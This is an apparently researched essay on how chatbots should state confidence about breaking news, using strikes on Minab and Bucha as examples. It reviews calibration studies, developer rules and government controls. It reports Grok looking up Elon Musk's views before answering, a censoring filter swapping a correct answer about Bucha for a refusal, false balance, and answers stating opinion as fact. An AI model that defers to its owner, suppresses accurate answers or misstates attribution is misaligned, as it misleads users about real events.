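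For Gaza, Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) separates who carried out a strike from whether it harmed civilians. A strike is "declared" if the attacker has accepted responsibility for it, and "likely" if at least two sources explicitly name the same attacker. Both sources may have copied a ministry, so "likely" doesn't guarantee independent evidence. "Contested" covers strikes whose attacker is disputed and strikes that no source attributes to anyone. "Fair" is also looser than in the general system, because local reporters often take Israel's responsibility for granted and don't name it. An AI system that cites one of these grades should therefore explain what it means for that conflict.

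### How accurate is a model's stated confidence?

Models vary widely in how well they quantify their uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models had to choose an answer and state the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

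| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each stated at 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting the true odds of being right. Flash-Lite got the same score as a hypothetical model that claimed certainty on every question and got 37% of them wrong. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

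The best models' results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to breaking news. On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25%, which the prompt had given as the figure for a random guess. Someone asking about an explosion won't supply four options or a number to use when the answer is unknown. The Brier score also improves when a model knows more of the answers, so part of the gap between models reflects their accuracy.

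Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. Developers may be able to correct this, because a model's internal activity can contain better information about its accuracy than the figure it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reading that internal signal and adjusting the stated confidence to match, which substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested. But even a perfect reading of the signal wouldn't help much if the model's sources had misled it.

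### Losing the speaker

An answer also conveys confidence through attribution. In the market case, "the rebels say that 60 people died" is certainly true on the first day, because they did say it, but "sixty people died" deserves a credence of at most 0.20. An answer that drops the attribution therefore states something that is probably false, without a number or hedge to warn the reader.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) assembled 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, including news articles and court filings. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions a reporter might ask about the documents. One researcher checked the answers sentence by sentence and found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of the 40. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to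 its responses.

The models seldom invented names or figures. More often, they added unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or presented someone's opinion as fact. For example, one model turned a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some answers kept a vague hedge such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way, which doesn't help a reader judge whether the speaker has a stake in the matter.

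The researchers tested these tools in the summer of 2025, and forty answers on one subject are too few for a precise error rate. NotebookLM's lower rate suggests that citations may help, but the tools differed in other ways. Citations also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a sentence can link to the rebels' press release and still state the death toll it gives as fact.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

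Hedges can make people more careful if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with a model over many turns and researchers added hedges to its output. When the hedges appeared only on wrong answers, people accepted 34% of those answers instead of 59%. Their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

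No real system can identify in advance which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers instead used the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 69% of the hedges fell on errors, and the effects were no longer statistically significant. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct answers that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The sample may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Still, these figures suggest that hedging a correct answer can reduce its acceptance more than hedging an error does.

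People also want to see the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking sites. Everyone saw how certain the system was and could open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was uncertain. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the verdict was right.

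People can find evidence useful and still judge it badly, and those who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations instead of the evidence. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on the sources behind an answer only 22% to 28% of the time. A chatbot should therefore describe its best evidence in the answer itself, with links for anyone who wants to check.

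The explanations of uncertainty came from CLUE, a method that traces a model's uncertainty to particular agreements and conflicts in the evidence (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*). CLUE first measures how widely the model's probability is spread over three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. It then finds pairs of passages that influenced the verdict, and a second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then generates an explanation of its uncertainty that refers to the three most influential pairs. For the market, the explanation might be that the residents' reports of a jet conflict with the government's statement that it had no aircraft in the area. That is more helpful than "I'm 70% sure", because the reader knows which conflict to look into.

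The evidence that CLUE improves explanations is modest. To test whether explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted extra words into the evidence given to the model and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed its uncertainty most. The correlation was slightly negative with ordinary prompting and positive with CLUE, but never higher than about 0.10.

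Twelve people also ranked three explanations of each verdict, two of them from versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. Random ranking would have put one first 67% of the time, so the raters showed almost no preference for CLUE on overall quality. The study did not compare CLUE with plain percentages or verbal hedges.

CLUE also deals only with uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence. Much of the uncertainty about a developing event exists because nobody has the relevant evidence, such as footage of the missile that hit the school in Minab. Finding a conflict between two passages also doesn't show which deserves more weight, so an answer that lists "the video" and "the denial" as conflicting evidence still has to say which is stronger.

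### Three answers about Minab

Suppose a user asks "Who hit the school in Minab?" on March 9, 2026, the day after the video of a Tomahawk hitting the clinic appeared. One possible answer defers to officials:

> It is not possible to say who carried out the strike on the school until the Pentagon finishes its investigation. Iran blames the United States and Israel, while President Trump has said that Iran was responsible.

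Another overstates the evidence:

> The United States did. Video confirms that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school and killed 175 people, most of them children. The attack was deliberate, and President Trump's claim that Iran did it is a lie.

A better answer treats each component separately:

> Based on the evidence available as of March 9, 2026, the United States almost certainly struck the school (above 95%). Satellite images show precise hits on the naval base beside it, and Reuters reports that US military investigators think American forces were probably responsible. A video released yesterday by an Iranian news agency shows what experts identify as a US Tomahawk missile hitting a clinic near the school, but it does not show the school being hit. President Trump blamed Iran on Saturday without giving evidence, and his defense secretary says the US is still investigating. There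 is no good evidence so far that the attackers knew the building was a school. Iranian officials report about 170 deaths, a figure outside journalists have not been able to check, but the toll is very likely above 100. Verified missile fragments from the school, footage of the first strikes or the Pentagon's findings could change this answer.

Most of the deferring answer is accurate. Its last sentence is wrong, because satellite images and the investigators' early view already pointed strongly to one country. A reader who knew nothing else might think the odds were even. The answer also leaves it to the accused military to settle the question, and the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings in November.

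The overstating answer names the right country, and its higher confidence gives it a slightly better Brier score on that claim than the careful answer. But going from 97% to 99% improves the score by less than 0.001, while giving 99% to the claim that the planners knowingly attacked a school would add a penalty of 0.98 if they didn't know. The answer also treats the video as footage of the school, and calls Trump's statement a lie without evidence of what he knew.

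Journalists also misdescribed the video. Newslaundry's *Trump blames Iran but evidence mounts it was US precision strike* (2026) reported on March 9 that the New York Times had confirmed that a Tomahawk struck the school. A chatbot that summarised the article accurately would still have overstated what the video showed.

The careful answer gives its conclusion first, then treats responsibility, knowledge and the death toll separately. Human Rights Watch (2026) had made a similar distinction two days earlier, calling the attack unlawful but asking both the United States and Israel to assess whether they were responsible. The answer names Iranian officials as the source of the toll because Iran had not let foreign journalists visit the site, as The Times of Israel noted in *Responsibility unclear for strike on girls’ school*. When the prosecutor later reduced the toll to 156, a reader of this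 answer would have had little to correct.

The date and the last sentence help anyone who reads the answer later. If a user returns with a news report about missile fragments, the system can say whether the fragments came from the school and update its confidence. ODNI asks analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one. A chatbot could do the same: "On March 9 I gave this more than 95%. Since then, a leaked finding has made it more certain."

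### Objections to careful answers

The careful answer gives its conclusion first, then includes the president's denial and says that it came without evidence. If the answer left the denial out, a user who had heard the president blame Iran would wonder whether the system had missed it. Some readers will see false balance in any answer that quotes a weak denial, and that is a real risk if the answer gives each side one sentence and stops, as the deferring answer nearly does. "Almost certainly the United States" favours one account because the evidence does, though other readers may object that it takes sides. ODNI requires analysts' judgements to be independent of political considerations, and moving an estimate towards 50% to avoid offending a government would break that rule.

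A hedge can also be empty. In Kent's example of a race with ten horses, one of which has three legs, telling a gambler that any of them could "possibly" win teaches him nothing. An AI system can test a sentence by asking whether it would read the same if the other side were responsible. "Responsibility remains disputed" would be true whether the United States, Israel or Iran had hit the school, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. "The video shows the clinic being hit, not the school" is also a caution, but it identifies the specific inference to avoid.

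The careful answer runs to nearly 150 words, and many people won't read that much. A shorter version can keep the most important distinctions:

> Based on the evidence available as of March 9, 2026, the United States almost certainly carried out the attack on the school, though it hasn't accepted responsibility. Satellite images and US investigators' early view both support this. President Trump blames Iran but has given no evidence. No public evidence shows that the attackers knew it was a school.

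The system can then give the death toll and the details of the video if the user asks. It shouldn't cut the date or the distinction between hitting a school and knowingly hitting one. If there is room for only one sentence, "almost certainly the United States, which is still investigating" is better than either extreme.

Refusing to answer prevents some errors but also some correct answers. When chatbots stopped refusing news questions between 2024 and 2025, they gave more false answers but also more correct ones. A refusal can also do harm that the company running the chatbot may not see, because the user may turn to a worse source. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

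Abstention works better as a last step, after a search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which a model checks answers to factual questions. If the model is confident from memory, it gives a verdict. If not, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still too uncertain. The researchers used questions with known answers to set a confidence threshold for each attempt, so that the error rate among the verdicts should stay below a chosen limit. To allow for luck in that sample, they use the highest plausible error rate, for example 10% if 5 of 100 verdicts were wrong.

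This guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, and questions about a sudden war or the capture of a president may not. The first step is also dangerous for recent events, because a model with high confidence from its training data that Maduro is president would answer without searching and miss his capture. A system should search whenever a question concerns something that may have happened after its knowledge cutoff, however confident it is.

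A system can also abstain on one part of a question and answer the others. Badshah and colleagues' method gives a single verdict or none, which suits trivia better than a question about a strike. On March 9, a chatbot that declined to estimate the death toll in Minab could still have told the user which country had almost certainly fired the missile.

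## What rules do developers and governments set?

A developer's instructions partly determine whether a chatbot names the country that fired a missile, hedges or declines to answer. Developers publish long documents describing the behaviour they want and train models to follow them. They also write system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and can change these within minutes. Governments add requirements as regulators and as customers.

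Most of these rules concern honesty or neutrality in general. Their implications for a developing event are easier to see in an example where a government denies a strike but verified footage points to its forces.

### Anthropic on official bodies

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, deals with this situation most directly. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to avoid showing more or less confidence than it has. On March 9, a Claude model that had found the satellite images of Minab and the Reuters report would have gone against this guidance by answering that nobody could name the attacker until the Pentagon finished its inquiry.

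Anthropic also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they create a false impression, and it calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

These rules apply once the model has reached a view, and they give little help in reaching one. A model that treats any ministry's word as strong evidence could report its confidence honestly and still be badly wrong. In its section on honesty, Anthropic gives no guidance on interested parties or copied reports, and it asks for balanced perspectives "where relevant" without explaining when they are relevant.

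Organisations that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can tell it not to answer certain questions, but they can't tell it to give users false information that could deceive them. A defence ministry could therefore run a public information service on Claude that refused to discuss a strike, but not one that falsely blamed rebels for it. Anthropic also says on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that it has some specialised models that don't fully fit the document, and that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

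### OpenAI on objectivity

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

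"Objectively" could mean following the evidence or keeping an equal distance from both parties, and these lead to different answers when one party denies a strike. OpenAI's 2025 version was closer to the first meaning, because it required the model to explain how much support each view had and to give each one space in proportion to that support. Under that rule, the satellite images of Minab would get much more weight than the president's remark.

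A rule that lets an AI system take a side when a user asks for one works better for a debate about tax than for a question about a missile attack. A user who asks "What happened in Minab?" hasn't asked the system to take a side, but a good answer would still say who probably carried out the attack.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A harder example for breaking news might set a detailed official denial against a video that investigators have located but that doesn't show the impact.

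Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A government might also demand changes by law. OpenAI (2025) promised to be transparent when it significantly adapted a model's behaviour, including because of local laws. This was one of the company's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports haven't changed. Disclosure would warn users that a law had affected the answers, but they would still have to find the missing evidence elsewhere.

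### xAI on the media

xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok, and in 2025 it changed them often. In about May it warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). In early July it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". On July 11 it added an instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and four days later it went back to an earlier prompt, The Decoder reports.

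The May wording is good advice about an official denial. The July wording targets only the media, and a model could easily apply it too broadly. A newspaper that geolocates a video and publishes the coordinates is a secondary source, but anyone can repeat its work. If this analysis deserves a likelihood ratio of 10, it should raise a 50% probability to 91%. A model that cut the ratio to 1.5 because of who published the analysis would reach only 60%. Discounting a source this way is the opposite of deferring to it but has the same fault, because the model still judges the speaker instead of the evidence the speaker can show.

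The Decoder reports that xAI told Grok 4 to look for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. This would help a model that had read only one side's press releases. But in the market case, the two parties' statements together settled almost nothing. A model could follow the instruction and never look for the tail fin in the crater, because that evidence doesn't represent any party.

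Grok 4 also searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said the model's reasoning was that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had written. According to Willison, the company then told it to rely on "independent" analysis. Without that correction, a post by Musk about a shooting could have influenced Grok's account of the shooting even if he knew nothing about it.

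Prompts are also easy to tamper with. In May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public. Publishing prompts helps outsiders catch such changes, but a prompt from 2025 is weak evidence of how Grok answers today.

In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app were much shorter. Google wanted the app to give several perspectives on political topics unless the user asked for just one, and it warned against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A wrong answer about who bombed a foreign market might not count as such an error. The guidelines gave no advice on weighing an official's word against footage.

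### Even-handedness about opinions and about facts

Companies have good reasons to keep chatbots neutral on political opinions. People disagree about abortion or immigration partly because they have different values, and a product with millions of users could push many of them the same way. But the same neutrality can make answers to factual questions less accurate. If the evidence supports a 97% probability that a claim is true and the system answers as if it were 50%, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, rises from about 0.03 to 0.25.

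One event can raise both kinds of question:

| Question about Minab | Kind of question | An even-handed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Fact | Hold Washington and Tehran to the same standard of evidence |
| Did the planners know it was a school? | Fact, with much less evidence | Same standard, lower credence |
| Were they reckless? | Fact judged against a legal standard | Give the facts, and name whoever has applied the standard |
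| Was the war justified? | Largely values | Describe the main positions fairly |

In the first row, an even-handed method correctly produces an answer that favors one side. Anthropic allows this. It wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, but says Claude can still assert that some things are false.

Users seem to want facts far more often than opinions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. More often, they asked, for example, where a candidate stood on an issue. Testing only whether a chatbot avoids endorsing candidates would miss most of what users ask it about politics.

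### The American order on "truth-seeking" models

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful about facts, put accuracy and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

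The first principle, read literally, supports the careful answer about Minab, and nothing in the order requires a model to agree with the president. But agencies decide whether a vendor has complied, and the president can fire their heads. If an official had complained in March that a model was "biased" for contradicting the president about Minab, an agency under the president would have judged the complaint.

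So far the government has applied the order mainly through contracts and paperwork. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts, to collect vendor documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that included the principles.

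A vendor that doesn't comply can lose its contract and may have to pay to remove its system. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. These could cover tools like the one behind the false report about a Chinese ship, where an error can do the most damage.

### Chinese and Russian requirements

China's rules on generative AI services for the public, in force since August 2023, require the services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. They also forbid false information and call for providers to improve accuracy. These aims conflict when an accurate answer embarrasses the state. For example, confirming that a video of police beating a protester is genuine could damage the country's image.

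A 2024 Chinese technical standard turned the rules into a test. To pass, a chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

Since March 2022, Russian law has allowed prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. In December 2022, a court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube video about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv.

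Russia's defence ministry claimed that the bodies in Bucha's streets were staged after its troops withdrew at the end of March 2022. The New York Times compared video of the bodies with satellite images and found that many had lain in the same places about three weeks earlier, while Russian troops held the town. The images almost rule out the ministry's account, but under Russian law anyone who relied on them in public risked prison.

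### Asking chatbots about the war in Ukraine

In January 2026, a project called Policy Genome published a small study of what chatbots tell users about the war in Ukraine. The project put seven questions to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Each question concerned a Russian propaganda narrative, such as the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Nilsson-Julien described the study for Euronews in *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

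| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Yandex, Russia) | Refused | Mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers | Mostly disinformation and Kremlin positions |
| DeepSeek (China) | Mostly accurate, fully or in part | Mostly accurate, fully or in part | 29% endorsed propaganda, 14% misleading |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Reliable on the whole | Reliable on the whole | Reliable on the whole |

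ChatGPT was the most accurate. The four Western chatbots did not spread Russian propaganda, but the researchers accused them of "false balance" in some answers.

When the researchers asked Alice in English whether the massacre was staged, it first gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a message saying it couldn't respond. The model could evidently produce the right answer, so a separate filter most likely removed it. Better training data or search wouldn't fix that.

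DeepSeek's percentages are imprecise because they come from only seven questions, so 29% is two answers and 14% is one. Two out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 71%. The results also don't show that a government ordered the difference between languages. DeepSeek may have learned from Russian-language text that contains more Kremlin material than text in other languages, and in the study of Latvia's election, AI assistants cited sources linked to hostile states far more often in Russian than in English.

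The charge of false balance is partly fair. When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok called the question "highly contentious" and said the answer depended on one's perspective. A good answer would have started with the fact that Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Part of the question is open to dispute, because "provoked" mixes facts with blame and historians can argue about what led to the decision to invade. Ihor Samokhodsky, who founded Policy Genome, suggested asking similar questions about Greenland or Venezuela, which would also test how chatbots handle American claims.

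### When a party to the event makes the rules

A government accused of a strike has a reason to prefer certain answers about it. If the government also regulates or buys the model, it can reward those answers, perhaps without having to ask for them. A company with a large federal contract at stake might decide on its own to make its model's answers about American strikes vaguer. Users would find this hard to detect, because a single vague answer looks much like honest caution, but researchers could compare the model's answers before and after a contract. This risk is an inference from incentives, and the American order includes no request for such changes.

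Defenders of the order reply that a customer may specify what it buys. The order covers federal purchases, and companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. Defenders also argue that someone has to define neutrality, that without government rules a few unelected executives decide what counts as bias, and that Grok's searches for Musk's opinions show this worry is reasonable. It also seems hard to object to a rule that requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty.

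These are good arguments for having such rules, but weaker arguments for letting an accused government enforce them. Developers often adapt one model for many customers, so a change made for the US government could also reach the public. A court or an independent evaluator could judge complaints about answers that concern the government's own conduct. The government could then still set standards as a customer, but it would not rule on complaints about answers concerning itself.

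Chinese and Russian officials defend their controls as protection against foreign influence and dangerous rumours. Vladimir Putin has warned against a Western monopoly in AI. Rumours can do serious harm, and American companies' models may well reflect American assumptions. A second source with different biases would help, but state control removes it. Sanctions and regulation restrict Russians' access to Western models, so a user who suspects that Alice's answer about Bucha is false can't easily ask another chatbot.

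Governments also have a practical reason not to want models that repeat official statements. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff knew who had hit the school in Minab a week before the president blamed Iran. If a White House aide had then asked a chatbot about the strike, a model that deferred to the president would have repeated his mistake to his own staff.
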